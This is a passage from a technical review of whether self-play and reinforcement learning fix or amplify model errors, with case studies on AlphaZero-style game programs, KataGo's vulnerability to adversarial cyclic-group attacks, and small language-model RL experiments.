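0.75 P(a) + 0.25 η(a),

where the noise values η(a) are positive and add up to 1. They come from a Dirichlet distribution, which at the usual settings gives most of the total to a few moves. In a position with 30 legal moves and the noise setting for chess, the neglected move would get a first visit within 800 simulations about half the time.

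One visit gives the move a share of 1/800, or 0.125%, barely above its prior of 0.1%. To get more visits, the move has to lead to a position that the network rates well, and the noise doesn't improve that rating. The program also adds noise only at the current board position, not at later positions in the search, so the search can miss a winning plan if its second move has a low prior.

### Connect Four and Chomp

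In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) compared AlphaZero-style programs with oracles in two games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid with six rows and seven columns, and the first to line up four wins. Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. On each turn, a player removes a square along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses.

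The Chomp oracle works backwards from the end of the game. It gives each position a Grundy number, the smallest non-negative whole number not assigned to any position reachable in one move. A Grundy number of zero means the player to move loses against perfect play. From any other position, the right moves are those that leave the opponent in a position with a Grundy number of zero.

Kong and colleagues trained three networks for each game and method, with 700 self-play games per round. Connect Four runs lasted 20 rounds and Chomp runs lasted 10. They mainly measured how often a move matched one of the oracle's best moves, both in 60 complete games and in a few dozen positions reached by random legal moves. They also recorded when the first mistake occurred. The table includes a version with oracle supervision, explained below.

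| | Connect Four | Chomp 9×10 | Chomp 10×11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, full games | 78.5% | 60.9% | 47.4% |
| Standard training, sampled positions | 58.9% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Oracle supervision, full games | 84.9% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Oracle supervision, sampled positions | 76.8% | 100% | 82.9% |

All 60 standard Connect Four games contained at least one mistake, and on average the first came within the first two moves. The program did worse in sampled positions than in its own games, but with only 56 sampled positions, the true figure could be from about 46% to 71%. The standard is also strict, because the solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so a move can count as a mistake without changing who should win.

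In the two square-board Chomp games that Kong and colleagues set out move by move, one at 9×9 and one at 10×10, the program played a winning move whenever it had one. The first player can win on square boards with a simple strategy of taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then answering each of the opponent's moves in one with the same move in the other.

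Rectangular boards have no such shortcut. On the 10×11 board, only one of the 110 possible first moves wins, and the standard program chose a wrong one in all 60 games. It also chose a wrong first move in every game on the 9×10 board. In the games shown in full, it played reliably only once few squares were left.

Oracle supervision adds a term to the training objective that raises the priors of the oracle's best moves, while leaving the search and the game results unchanged. With this term, the network played full games of rectangular Chomp perfectly or nearly perfectly, so it could represent good play there. Standard training had apparently not provided a strong enough signal to find it. The gains in Connect Four were smaller, and still no game was perfect.

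Even the supervised program was less reliable in positions that its own games did not usually reach. On the 10×11 board, it made all 793 winning moves correctly in its own games but failed in 6 of the 35 sampled positions. In its own games, perfect play from the opening had kept it out of positions it could not play correctly.

Game results can also mislabel positions. Every position in a game gets the final result as its target, so a lost position counts as a win if the opponent later blunders. In the standard Connect Four games, this happened for 117 of 814 lost positions (14%). Better play does not always lead to fewer wrong labels. On the 9×10 Chomp board, they were more common with oracle supervision (14%) than without it (3%), although the supervised program played far better.

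Kong and colleagues tested only the final networks, so they did not measure whether errors grew during training. Their runs were also short. Each Connect Four network trained on 14,000 games, while Grupen and colleagues used 7.5 million and report that training reached an optimal strategy from the opening position. The mistakes are best read as errors that training had not yet corrected, and a longer run might have removed many of them.

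### Nim and parity

Earlier work on Nim found a difficulty similar to Chomp's. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from one heap at a time, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Both games are impartial, meaning the two players have the same moves available.

To play Nim perfectly, a player writes each heap size in binary and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, any move that makes every count even is correct.

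The rule is easy to compute but hard for a neural network to learn from examples, because it relies on parity (whether a count is even or odd), which depends on every digit. Hiding a single heap can remove all the information about who is winning, whereas seeing most of a chessboard usually gives a fair idea.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. After 500 rounds, the value network identified the winning side in about 90% of positions with five heaps, a little over 60% with six, and about 50% with seven, which is no better than chance. With seven heaps, the move probabilities from the policy network were also close to random.

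Yet the seven-heap program's Elo rating, based on games against its own earlier versions, rose for about 420 rounds before levelling off. The program had become better at beating those versions without learning to judge positions in general. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which wins from the opening, from an expert, which plays correctly from any position. The program was becoming a better champion, but most of its errors remained.

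In a more extreme example, five heaps contain 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 counters, and the only winning move takes seven from the last heap. The trained network gave a prior of 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. The search visited the winning move only once in 65,536 simulations and about nine times in four million. Visiting the move once did not lead the search to favor it, presumably because the network also evaluated the resulting position incorrectly.

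Training amplified this error. An untrained network would spread its probability roughly evenly over the 23 legal moves, giving each about 4%. Training raised the losing move's probability to 97.4% and cut the winning move's to 0.2% or less. However, Zhou and Riis chose this single position as an illustration, so it does not show how often training had this effect. The comparison with an untrained network also does not show whether further training would strengthen the errors of a program that already plays well.

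Two control experiments suggest that the network is the main source of the trouble. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table that stored a separate entry for each five-heap position. Its move accuracy reached about 80%, roughly twice the network's. In the second, they changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which removed the need to compute parity. The network then learned the best strategy within ten rounds. Both experiments used five heaps, so they do not rule out further problems with search on larger boards.

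Riis later proposed giving the network several recent positions instead of one, because the changes between them can reveal the structure of Nim. When Kong and colleagues tried this on rectangular Chomp boards, the share of correct moves in full games fell from 60.9% to 48.3% on the 9×10 board and was almost unchanged on the 10×11 board. They point out that a move in Nim changes one heap while a move in Chomp can remove a whole block of squares, so the extra positions could still help in Nim.

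### Positions that training seldom visits

Tic-tac-toe is small enough for researchers to check every position. Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero on it for 500,000 games, until it played optimally against an oracle. They compared the network's value for each legal position with the true value. The squared error, which can be at most 4, was above 3 in about 4% of positions. In many of these, the network predicted a near-certain loss for a player who could force a win.

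The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. When Grupen and colleagues instead started each training game from a random position, errors above 3 disappeared, so the network could learn the correct values when trained on those positions. Ordinary self-play had stopped reaching them because good players avoid most of the ways a game can go.

These mistakes did no harm in normal play. The priors often ranked the winning move highest even when the value estimate was wrong, and the search could make up for errors in both the priors and the value estimate. An unusual opponent might still exploit these mistakes.

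Connect Four has too many positions to check exhaustively, so Grupen and colleagues made a trained program play the move with the smallest share of search visits at every turn. In 100,000 games, this uncovered 52,768 endgame positions with a squared value error above 1. The average error was 2.36. A modified training method added mirrored, rotated and colour-swapped positions and sometimes chose moves by value alone, which reduced the average to 1.29. Part of that improvement may be a selection effect, because the researchers had chosen positions where the original program made large errors.

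Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, examined the effect of frequency more directly. They ranked Connect Four positions by their frequency in training games. The frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the thousandth most common position appears about a thousandth as often as the most common one. Neumann and Gros compared each network's values with those from an exact solver.

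The networks' error tended to rise with rarity, even though rarer positions were easier to solve. Most of the rarer positions came from later in the game, when fewer continuations were left, and the solver's running time fell exponentially with frequency rank. Training had reduced error first on the most frequent positions, including those that take the most calculation. Larger networks were more accurate, so nothing in the Connect Four results suggests that the networks were getting worse on rare positions.

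### Chess endgames at two stages of training

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested two networks from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers built on AlphaZero's method, on chess endgames. One network came from shortly after the start of training, after 60 updates, and the other was a much stronger one from later in the same series. They checked the networks' moves against endgame tablebases, which list the correct result and best moves for every position with few enough pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

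The table shows the total number of mistakes in six four-piece endgames, covering 20.6 million positions. The results for 1,600 simulations come from Haque's 2021 thesis, also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*.

| Simulations per move | Early network | Late network |
|---|---|---|
| None (highest prior) | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 47,581 (0.23%) |
| 400 | 171,936 (0.83%) | 714 (0.003%) |
| 1,600 | 79,991 (0.39%) | 89 (0.0004%) |

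Mistakes fell in all six endgames at every search budget, and the proportional drop was largest with the most search. Without search, the late network made about 43 times fewer mistakes than the early one, and with 1,600 simulations it made about 900 times fewer. If training had commonly strengthened the errors that search cannot fix, a smaller proportional drop with more search would be more likely.

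This is strong evidence of correction on average, but the late network was also larger, so extra training was not the only difference. The total number of errors can also fall even if the late network gets some positions wrong that the earlier one got right. A position-by-position comparison would show any such losses, but neither publication reports one.

The remaining errors were most frequent in the rarer kinds of position. In queen-against-rook endgames, only about 3% of the tested positions were draws. Without search, the late network made mistakes in 2.0% of the draws and 0.15% of the wins. Haque and colleagues also found more errors at distances from checkmate that had fewer positions. However, they counted positions in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games, so the link with training frequency is indirect.

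One of their examples suggests how the training loop could make an error worse. In a winning position, the late network gave a slightly higher prior to the winning pawn move (35.6%) than to a king move that only draws (34.8%). Searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose the king move because the network's evaluation of the resulting position was too high. The program settled on the pawn move only after about 2,700 simulations. Leela uses 800 simulations per move in self-play, so if this position came up in training, the search would probably train the network to give the wrong move the higher prior. The late network makes few errors, which suggests that such cases rarely cause lasting errors in small endgames.

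*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) repeated the comparison with a newer version of Leela and some five-piece endgames. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones. Searching 400 positions again removed most of the mistakes in the endgames examined. The newer version made 173 mistakes with a king and queen against a lone king, where Haque's late network had made none. But the study used a different network and limited the engines to similar playing strengths, so this does not show that further training made Leela worse.

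### Forgotten openings in Oware

Neumann and Gros found that AlphaZero's Elo rating in Checkers and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Other training settings produced stronger Oware programs, so the decline did not come from reaching perfect play.

In both games players remove pieces from the board, so many games pass through the same small set of endings. This makes late positions unusually common in the training data. In Oware, more than 80% of the distinct positions outside the 160 or so most common are late ones. Larger Oware networks predicted results more accurately in late positions and less accurately in early ones. Accuracy is more useful in early positions, because a search can often solve an ending by brute force but needs accurate predictions in the opening.

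The largest Oware network also became worse at early positions towards the end of training. Its error on them fell, levelled off and then rose, while its error on late positions and its average error kept falling. This is the clearest sign in these experiments of amplification over the course of a run.

Neumann and Gros suggest that changing training targets cause the problem. As the players improve, the usual result from an early position changes, while the result from a late position is nearly fixed. Earlier research found that changing targets can leave parts of a network inactive. A network that loses capacity this way might retain what it learned about the many late positions, where results are stable, and forget the openings. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

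The errors in the Oware experiment are also measured against the results of self-play games, not an oracle's values. Results from early positions might have become harder to predict without the network's judgement getting worse. The lower Elo ratings of large networks suggest a real loss, but they compare networks of different sizes, not different stages of one run. For Checkers, Neumann and Gros report only the drop in Elo and the unusual frequencies, not separate errors for early and late positions.

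It should be possible to test exactly whether the Oware network's opening play became less accurate during training, by comparing saved versions of the network with a solver for the same rules. Sadmine and colleagues mention that Romein and Bal solved awari, a version of the same game, and used the solution to measure the mistakes of two champion programs.

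## Blind spots of Go programs

Perfect play is unknown for full-size Go, so researchers look for positions that a program far above human level gets wrong and an ordinary player gets right. The best-documented examples come from KataGo, an open-source program that learns through the same loop of search and self-play as AlphaZero.

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A cyclic group forms a closed loop, usually around some of the opponent's stones.

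### An adversary that amateurs can beat

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. An earlier adversary had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, so the researchers blocked this with a fixed rule before training the new one.

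In a typical game, the adversary falls far behind while KataGo builds a large group around some of the adversary's stones. Once the group closes into a loop, the adversary surrounds it from outside and captures it. KataGo lost all 1,048 games when it played without search. With 4,096 visits (search simulations) per move, which made it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

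Amateurs can beat this adversary, so it does not win through general skill. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the research team, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

In most of the lost games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move. The project's *Game analysis* page describes a game in which the estimate fell from 91% to below 1% between two of KataGo's turns, then rose back above 99%. In another game, KataGo missed a move that would have saved its group and that a person who had played for only a few months might have found.

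More search helps, but not reliably. The same page lists five games with positions where KataGo failed to find the right move even after a billion visits. As in Nim, the network also misevaluates many of the positions the search reaches.

### Counting liberties around a loop

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network learned a way of counting liberties that fails on loops of stones. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which most layers pass information only between neighbouring points. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. For example, if a stone receives a total of three from the east and has one liberty of its own, it passes four to the west.

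Counting liberties this way works on a group without a loop, because each liberty enters a total only once. In a group with a loop, the total can return to its starting point and keep growing as the same liberties are added again. A group with six liberties might then appear to have twelve or eighteen, and so look safe when it is about to lose a race to capture.

Wu estimated that large cyclic groups that are not safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. The simple count would therefore work in more than 99.9% of cases, and a correct method would use more of the network's capacity for almost no reward. In this extreme case of the shortcut problem, training would favour the simple count if the correct method introduced a mistake in just one ordinary position in 500. Wu was more than 70% confident that this combination of network design and scarce data was the main cause.

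The loop itself seems to matter. When Wu edited positions so that the surrounding group no longer formed a loop but still enclosed the opponent's stones, KataGo's misjudgement disappeared. Three other programs of the same type, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, also badly misjudged cyclic groups, so the error is not specific to one training run.

The role of the convolutional design is less certain. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate any two points on the board within a single layer. Trained by self-play, the program reached roughly the level of the best human players with 32,768 visits. An adversary adapted to the transformer won 78% of games against it, even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer,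 won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The transformer may have learned a similar shortcut, but passing totals between neighbours cannot be the only cause of the weakness.

Network architecture still makes some difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a convolutional network with one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers, starting games from 24 openings that already contained a cyclic group. The original adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the mixed one in 23.9%. Part of the gap may exist because the adversary had trained only against convolutional networks.

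Ju and colleagues also measured how well each network predicted which player would own the stones in the loop. The squared error, which can be at most 4, was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. A network that always predicted "uncertain" would score about 1. The mixed network was therefore much less overconfident, but its predictions were still no better on average than that baseline.

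Both of these networks learned from a million games between strong human players, without any self-play, so the error can arise without reinforcement learning. Large cyclic groups are rare in human games too, and a network that encounters few of them during either kind of training can get them wrong.

Self-play might still have made the error worse. Wang and colleagues found that the adversary trained against the latest KataGo network also worked well against one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a still earlier one. An attack that worked on the earliest of these networks also transferred poorly to the later ones, so each network probably had its own version of the weakness, and each attack was fitted to its target. The adversary's failure against the earliest network therefore doesn't show that the weakness developed during training.

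KataGo's developers publish networks from the whole training run, so a researcher could run a cleaner test by giving each network the same set of cyclic positions and tracking how wrong and how confident its evaluations were. Without such a test, the cyclic error is best described as one that self-play did not correct.

### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. After two months, Wu reported that the network's judgements of many cyclic positions had shifted dramatically and were still improving. The network could evidently learn these cases once they appeared in its training games.

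By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer beat KataGo reliably, but researchers then retrained it against the repaired networks. The table combines results from Wang and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues, and *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
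| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |

The table shows that each repaired network was still vulnerable to some new variant of the attack, even the May 2024 network, which had trained on positions from the adversary that beat its predecessor. Because the researchers trained a different adversary against each network, the table does not show whether KataGo was becoming more or less vulnerable over time.

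Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve loops. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones where it would normally capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This lets the adversary rescue a group that should have died. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but became much less effective when KataGo searched more.

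They then tried a more thorough repair. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The final network lost 42% of games to the final adversary at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that network, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

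KataGo kept losing because each new adversary found a cyclic position slightly different from those in the training games. To a human player, the differences are subtle and make the positions no harder. Forgetting does not explain the losses, since each new version of KataGo, given at least 16 visits, could usually beat every adversary that came before it.

In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says the program now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved. Cyclic groups, whose stones form a loop, can differ in their liberties, the size of their eyes (enclosed empty points) and the number of other groups involved in the fight. Added training examples cover many of these combinations, but some will always be missing. People can usually apply the idea after a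 few examples.

The interview describes another rule of thumb that fails on loops. Players often judge whether an eye will last by counting how many of the four diagonal points around it the opponent controls. Both eyes in a shape known as the two-headed dragon look false by this rule, but the group survives because it forms a loop. Cyclic groups may therefore expose other errors besides wrong liberty counts.

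KataGo's developers released transformer-based networks in 2026. In its notice *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the commercial analysis service AI Sensei reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. This is encouraging, but it is not a test on cyclic groups, to which the earlier transformer was still vulnerable.

A human victory over KataGo in July 2026 also provides little evidence about this weakness. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won the match 2–1 with a two-stone advantage in each game. According to a Hong Kong newspaper report, 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. That game was mainly a contest over territory, without a large fight in the middle.

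### Training on a single problem

An earlier experiment shows how much a program can improve when its training games start from the positions it gets wrong. *Igo Hatsuyoron* is a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713, and many players consider its 120th problem the hardest ever composed. It has strange shapes and races between large groups, and one early choice can matter a hundred moves later. Go programs missed many of the key moves.

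In 2019, Jane Street, the trading firm where KataGo began, described a week of training devoted to this problem. The training started from KataGo's strongest network at the time. About 70% of the self-play games were based on the problem, and the rest were ordinary games that kept the program good at normal play. Of the games based on the problem, about one in six began at its starting position, and the others began at random points in lines that human analysts or KataGo had explored. The training did not label which moves people thought were best.

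KataGo later rediscovered most of the surprising moves that human analysts had found, including a very odd one that it found only in the last few days. It also suggested three new moves. The best line known to humans had Black winning by three points, but KataGo's new line had White winning by one or two. Early human analysis seemed to support the new moves but did not settle the question.

The improvement suggests that the main obstacle had been a lack of relevant games, as with the tic-tac-toe positions that AlphaZero rarely reached. However, no comparison run started only from the problem's opening position, so it is unclear whether self-play would have found the important lines without help. Even after the week of training, KataGo badly misjudged some lines and needed tens of thousands of simulations to settle on the right move in others.

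The same approach has helped on small boards. According to the Go Magic interview, KataGo was initially too unreliable to build an opening guide for 9×9 Go, so its creator trained a special network for several months on a wider range of positions, including many that KataGo had misjudged. Errors remained, and a February 2026 update to KataGo's published 9×9 opening books resolved various blind spots and changed some lines from draws to wins or losses.

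### A ladder that a later network misplayed

The forum post *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (sunshower, December 2021) raises the possibility that training made KataGo worse at a particular position. KataGo chose a losing move there because it wrongly expected a ladder to work. A ladder is a zigzag chase across the board in which the attacker repeatedly reduces the fleeing group to one liberty, and the result can depend on a single stone on the far side. The strongest network of its size still chose the losing move after more than 500,000 simulations. The final network from KataGo's previous training run handled the ladder without difficulty.

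The user had found the position about six months earlier and waited to see whether further training would fix it. It did not, and the user asked whether training might be introducing new blind spots. KataGo's creator replied that the program was misreading a deep tactic that breaks the ladder, and that this was "not exactly a blind spot".

Ordinary ladders should be easy for KataGo. Its creator, posting as lightvector, explained in *A new run of KataGo released* that the program calculates which stones an opponent can capture in a ladder and gives the network this information as an input. The network only has to learn how to use it, so a misread tactic around the ladder is more plausible than a general inability to recognise ladders.

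A single case like this is weak evidence of amplification, because a network is likely to get worse at some positions even when training goes well. Suppose an old network misplays 2% of difficult positions, a new one misplays 1%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 10,000 difficult positions, the new network would fix 198 of the old one's 200 errors but make 98 errors that the old one did not. Someone looking for positions that the new network plays worse could find dozens, even though training halved the error rate.

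The ladder case shows that a later network can lose to a tactic that an earlier one handled, and that months of further self-play may not correct the mistake. To show that training tends to cause this kind of failure, researchers would need to choose a set of ladder positions in advance and test both networks on all of them.

### Endgames with exact answers

Some Go endgames can be solved exactly. If safe stones divide the board into separate small areas, a solver can analyse each area and combine the results. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to test two KataGo networks. In their 22 hard puzzles, White can win by half a point but usually has only one or two winning moves. They also tested 126 positions from perfectly played continuations, and most of these positions offer more winning moves. The table shows how often each network chose a winning move.

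| | Weaker network | Stronger network |
|---|---|---|
| Hard puzzles, no search | 40.0% | 58.2% |
| Hard puzzles, 100 visits | 43.6% | 73.6% |
| Easier positions, no search | 78.4% | 94.3% |
| Easier positions, 100 visits | 84.0% | 98.3% |

The stronger network did better on both sets, which is some evidence that performance on hard positions doesn't generally get worse. But it was also larger, as with the two Leela networks, and the averages could hide individual positions on which it did worse.

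KataGo, using 500 visits per move, kept the win in 90.8% of games when it played out the easier positions against the solver. This rate is lower than its accuracy on single moves because one mistake anywhere in the sequence can lose a half-point win.

The stronger network's accuracy rose at first and then fell as Husna and Müller increased the search towards 102,400 visits. In one puzzle, it found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one after a longer search. It gave similar estimates to winning and losing moves, so the extra search had little basis for distinguishing them.

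Husna and Müller found that the network often preferred a simple capture to a move worth slightly more. Self-play may do little to correct this, because such a small difference does not change the winner in most games.

### AlphaGo's two policies

Reinforcement learning can also make a policy stronger on its own but less useful to a search. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began with a network trained to predict the moves of strong human players. DeepMind then trained a copy by policy gradient in games against its own earlier versions. Without search, the copy won more than 80% of games against the original.

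DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo reported that the program played better with a network trained on human games guiding its search than with one trained further by reinforcement learning. The researchers suggested that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. If the network favours the wrong move, the search may neglect the right one.

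Reinforcement learning still helped AlphaGo's value network, which worked better when it learned from games played by the improved policy. The comparison supports the idea that losing variety weakens play. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning made AlphaGo's existing mistakes more common, because it measured overall playing strength rather than errors on particular positions.

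## Controlled experiments on small reasoning tasks

On a small artificial task, a researcher can train a model from scratch on data that contains a chosen error at a chosen frequency, decide which problems are hard, and compute the right answer to every one. AlphaGo's developers could not choose which mistakes their network started with, and nobody can list every mistake it made. The arithmetic experiments with faulty checks varied the reward. Other experiments keep the reward accurate and vary the starting model or the structure of the problems.

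### Rare solutions that become common

The parity of a string of bits, written as +1 and −1, is their product. It depends on every bit, which made Nim hard for AlphaZero-style networks, but you can compute it one easy step at a time by keeping a running product. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained small language models from scratch on strings of 50 bits. A fraction p of the training examples wrote out all 50 running products, and the rest gave only the final answer.

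The models soon learned the long solutions but not the short ones. They wrote a long, correct solution with probability p and otherwise guessed, so their accuracy was p + (1 − p)/2, or 62.5% when p was 25%. When the models always wrote the most likely next token instead of sampling, accuracy at that value of p stayed at 50% even after more than ten million examples.

Without sampling, accuracy jumps to 100% once p passes one third. A long solution always begins with the first bit, and a guess matches the first bit half the time. After writing the first bit, the model therefore continues with probability

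p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p),

which is above one half only if p is above one third.

Reinforcement learning raises p above this threshold. Suppose each round trains the model to imitate its own correct samples. This keeps all the long solutions but only half of the guesses, so p becomes 2p/(1 + p), and the odds of a long solution double. One round is enough to raise p from 25% to above one third, while starting from 1% takes six rounds. In experiments with p at 25%, accuracy measured without sampling rose from chance to 100% after very little further training with most of the reinforcement learning methods tested, including GRPO.

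The long solutions must be present before reinforcement learning begins, because it multiplies their share and cannot raise it from zero. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that, for a simplified linear model, the procedure is efficient provided the share of long solutions does not shrink exponentially with the number of bits. The model also needs time to learn the long solutions. When reinforcement learning began too early, answers sometimes became longer without becoming correct.

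Here training removed the model's main error instead of amplifying it. But parity is a favourable case because the good method is always right and every string is about equally hard. A success on one string therefore strengthens the method that works on all of them.

### Settling on one style

Most training data contains several methods for solving problems, some better than others. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on general mathematical text and up to three sets of worked problems. Two of the sets contained solutions written as code, each in its own recognisable style, and the third contained solutions in ordinary language. They then trained the models using PPO with a correct reward on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and tracked the style of every answer.

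Within one pass of reinforcement learning over the problems, a 150-million-parameter model that had trained on all three sets was answering almost entirely in the code style of one of them, TinyGSM. Its accuracy rose, but its pass@64 declined slightly towards the end. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the base model, it kept writing some answers in ordinary language and reached similar accuracy without the decline in pass@64. The other styles may therefore have allowed the model to solve a few problems that it could not solve in TinyGSM's style.

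During reinforcement learning, models usually settled on the answer style that was most accurate at the start, but not always. One model began with 28% of its answers in the TinyGSM style and 62% in a rival code style, and it still settled on TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of rival data in pretraining, the starting mixture of answers was similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but the model settled on the rival style and its overall accuracy fell.

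If each style had a fixed accuracy, exact training would end with the most accurate one, so the fixed-accuracy model does not explain this run. A style may instead improve with practice, which would favor whichever style the model happens to use most in the first few updates. The run shows that a correct reward can make a worse style more common, but its results are averages over the whole test set, so they do not show what happened on hard problems.

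### Planted errors

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) chose the errors their model started with. They used easy multiple-choice science questions and put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each. They then used supervised training to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to answer as one of two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the opposite. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

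The researchers next applied GRPO to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model then answered as Alice almost every time. Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B, although the questions were the same. Training under label B had the reverse effect. In a model 27 times larger, accuracy likewise rose from 46% to 92% under one label and fell from 44% to zero under the other.

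Refusals are a special kind of error, so another version replaced them with wrong answers. Under the label it could not handle, a character gave the letter after the correct one, for example C when the answer was B. Training under label A raised accuracy there from 40% to 65% and cut accuracy under label B from 40% to 15%. Barzdukas and colleagues report only accuracy, but if the model could identify the right answer equally often under both labels, an estimated 65% of its answers under label B were the letter after the correct one.

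Here, a correct reward amplified an error whose starting frequency the researchers had set. The effect also occurred without artificial labels, in a version where Alice answered science questions and refused reading-comprehension questions, and Bob did the reverse. Training on reading comprehension raised accuracy on those questions from 17% to 34% and lowered accuracy on the science questions from 36.5% to zero.

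However, the planted errors were on rare instances rather than hard ones. The model could answer the questions well when it answered as the right character, and reinforcement learning never included the label on which it got worse. The setup also links skill on one kind of question to failure on the other as tightly as possible, because the name at the start of an answer determines everything after it. The habits of real models may be much more loosely linked.

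In another experiment, training failed to correct some errors but did not cause them. The questions were labelled by year, and every character refused those from 2027. Training on questions from 2025 and then from 2026 improved accuracy on each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero because training had no response other than refusal to reinforce.

### Decisions that become firmer

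In the locked-chest puzzles, a key usually works, but a few chests need a hammer. Training mostly improved decisions when the original data often showed players switching tools. For a lock that changes in 5% of games, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues compared the probability of choosing the hammer with the best choice.

| | Chance the lock has changed | Hammer, before training | Hammer, after training | Better choice |
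|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| After two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |

The model began by copying the uncertainty in its data and ended closer to always making the better choice. After one failure, the key is the better choice on average, but 21% of the chests already need the hammer. On those chests, the chance of wasting the next move on the key rose from about 78% to 90%. The model cannot yet tell these chests from ordinary ones, so making a better decision on average makes this error more frequent on them. If the game allows another move, the model can still switch to the hammer after the next failure.

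When the original data rarely showed the switch, most runs ended at one of two extremes. Of 210 runs on nine kinds of obstacle, 138 learned to switch on none of them, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. In one run, the probability of switching on one kind of obstacle rose by 93 percentage points even though the model had never tried the right tool there during training, because the switch had spread from the other obstacles. When training continued, 21 of 30 unsuccessful runs learned to switch. An experiment with a single run could therefore show either rescue or amplification from the same starting point.

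### Planning and execution

A model can fail on a maths problem because it chooses the wrong steps or because it carries out the right steps badly. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) used a language model to grade the choice of steps and their execution separately in solutions to high-school competition problems. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters chose suitable steps for most of the problems. Reinforcement learning with GRPO mainly improved execution. On test problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained most, about 35 points, on those it had solved about 60% of the time before training. After training, it still solved none of the test problems that it had previously failed in all 64 attempts, a limit that Qin, Park and colleagues call the coverage wall.

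To study the limit in a controlled setting, the researchers built a task that resembles following directions through a tree of possible solutions. The task has 20 states and 20 actions, and a fixed table gives the state that each action leads to. Each problem supplies a starting state and a coded sequence that determines the next five to ten actions. Planning means decoding the actions, and execution means correctly recalling each new state. The original training data also contained hints that often, but not always, accompanied particular actions. In the problems used for reinforcement learning and testing, the hints were random.

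A small model trained from scratch on 200,000 examples solved about 40% of the test problems before reinforcement learning. Training it with GRPO on 128 problems made its success rate much less sensitive to the sampling temperature but raised pass@128 only slightly, similar to what happens in real mathematics.

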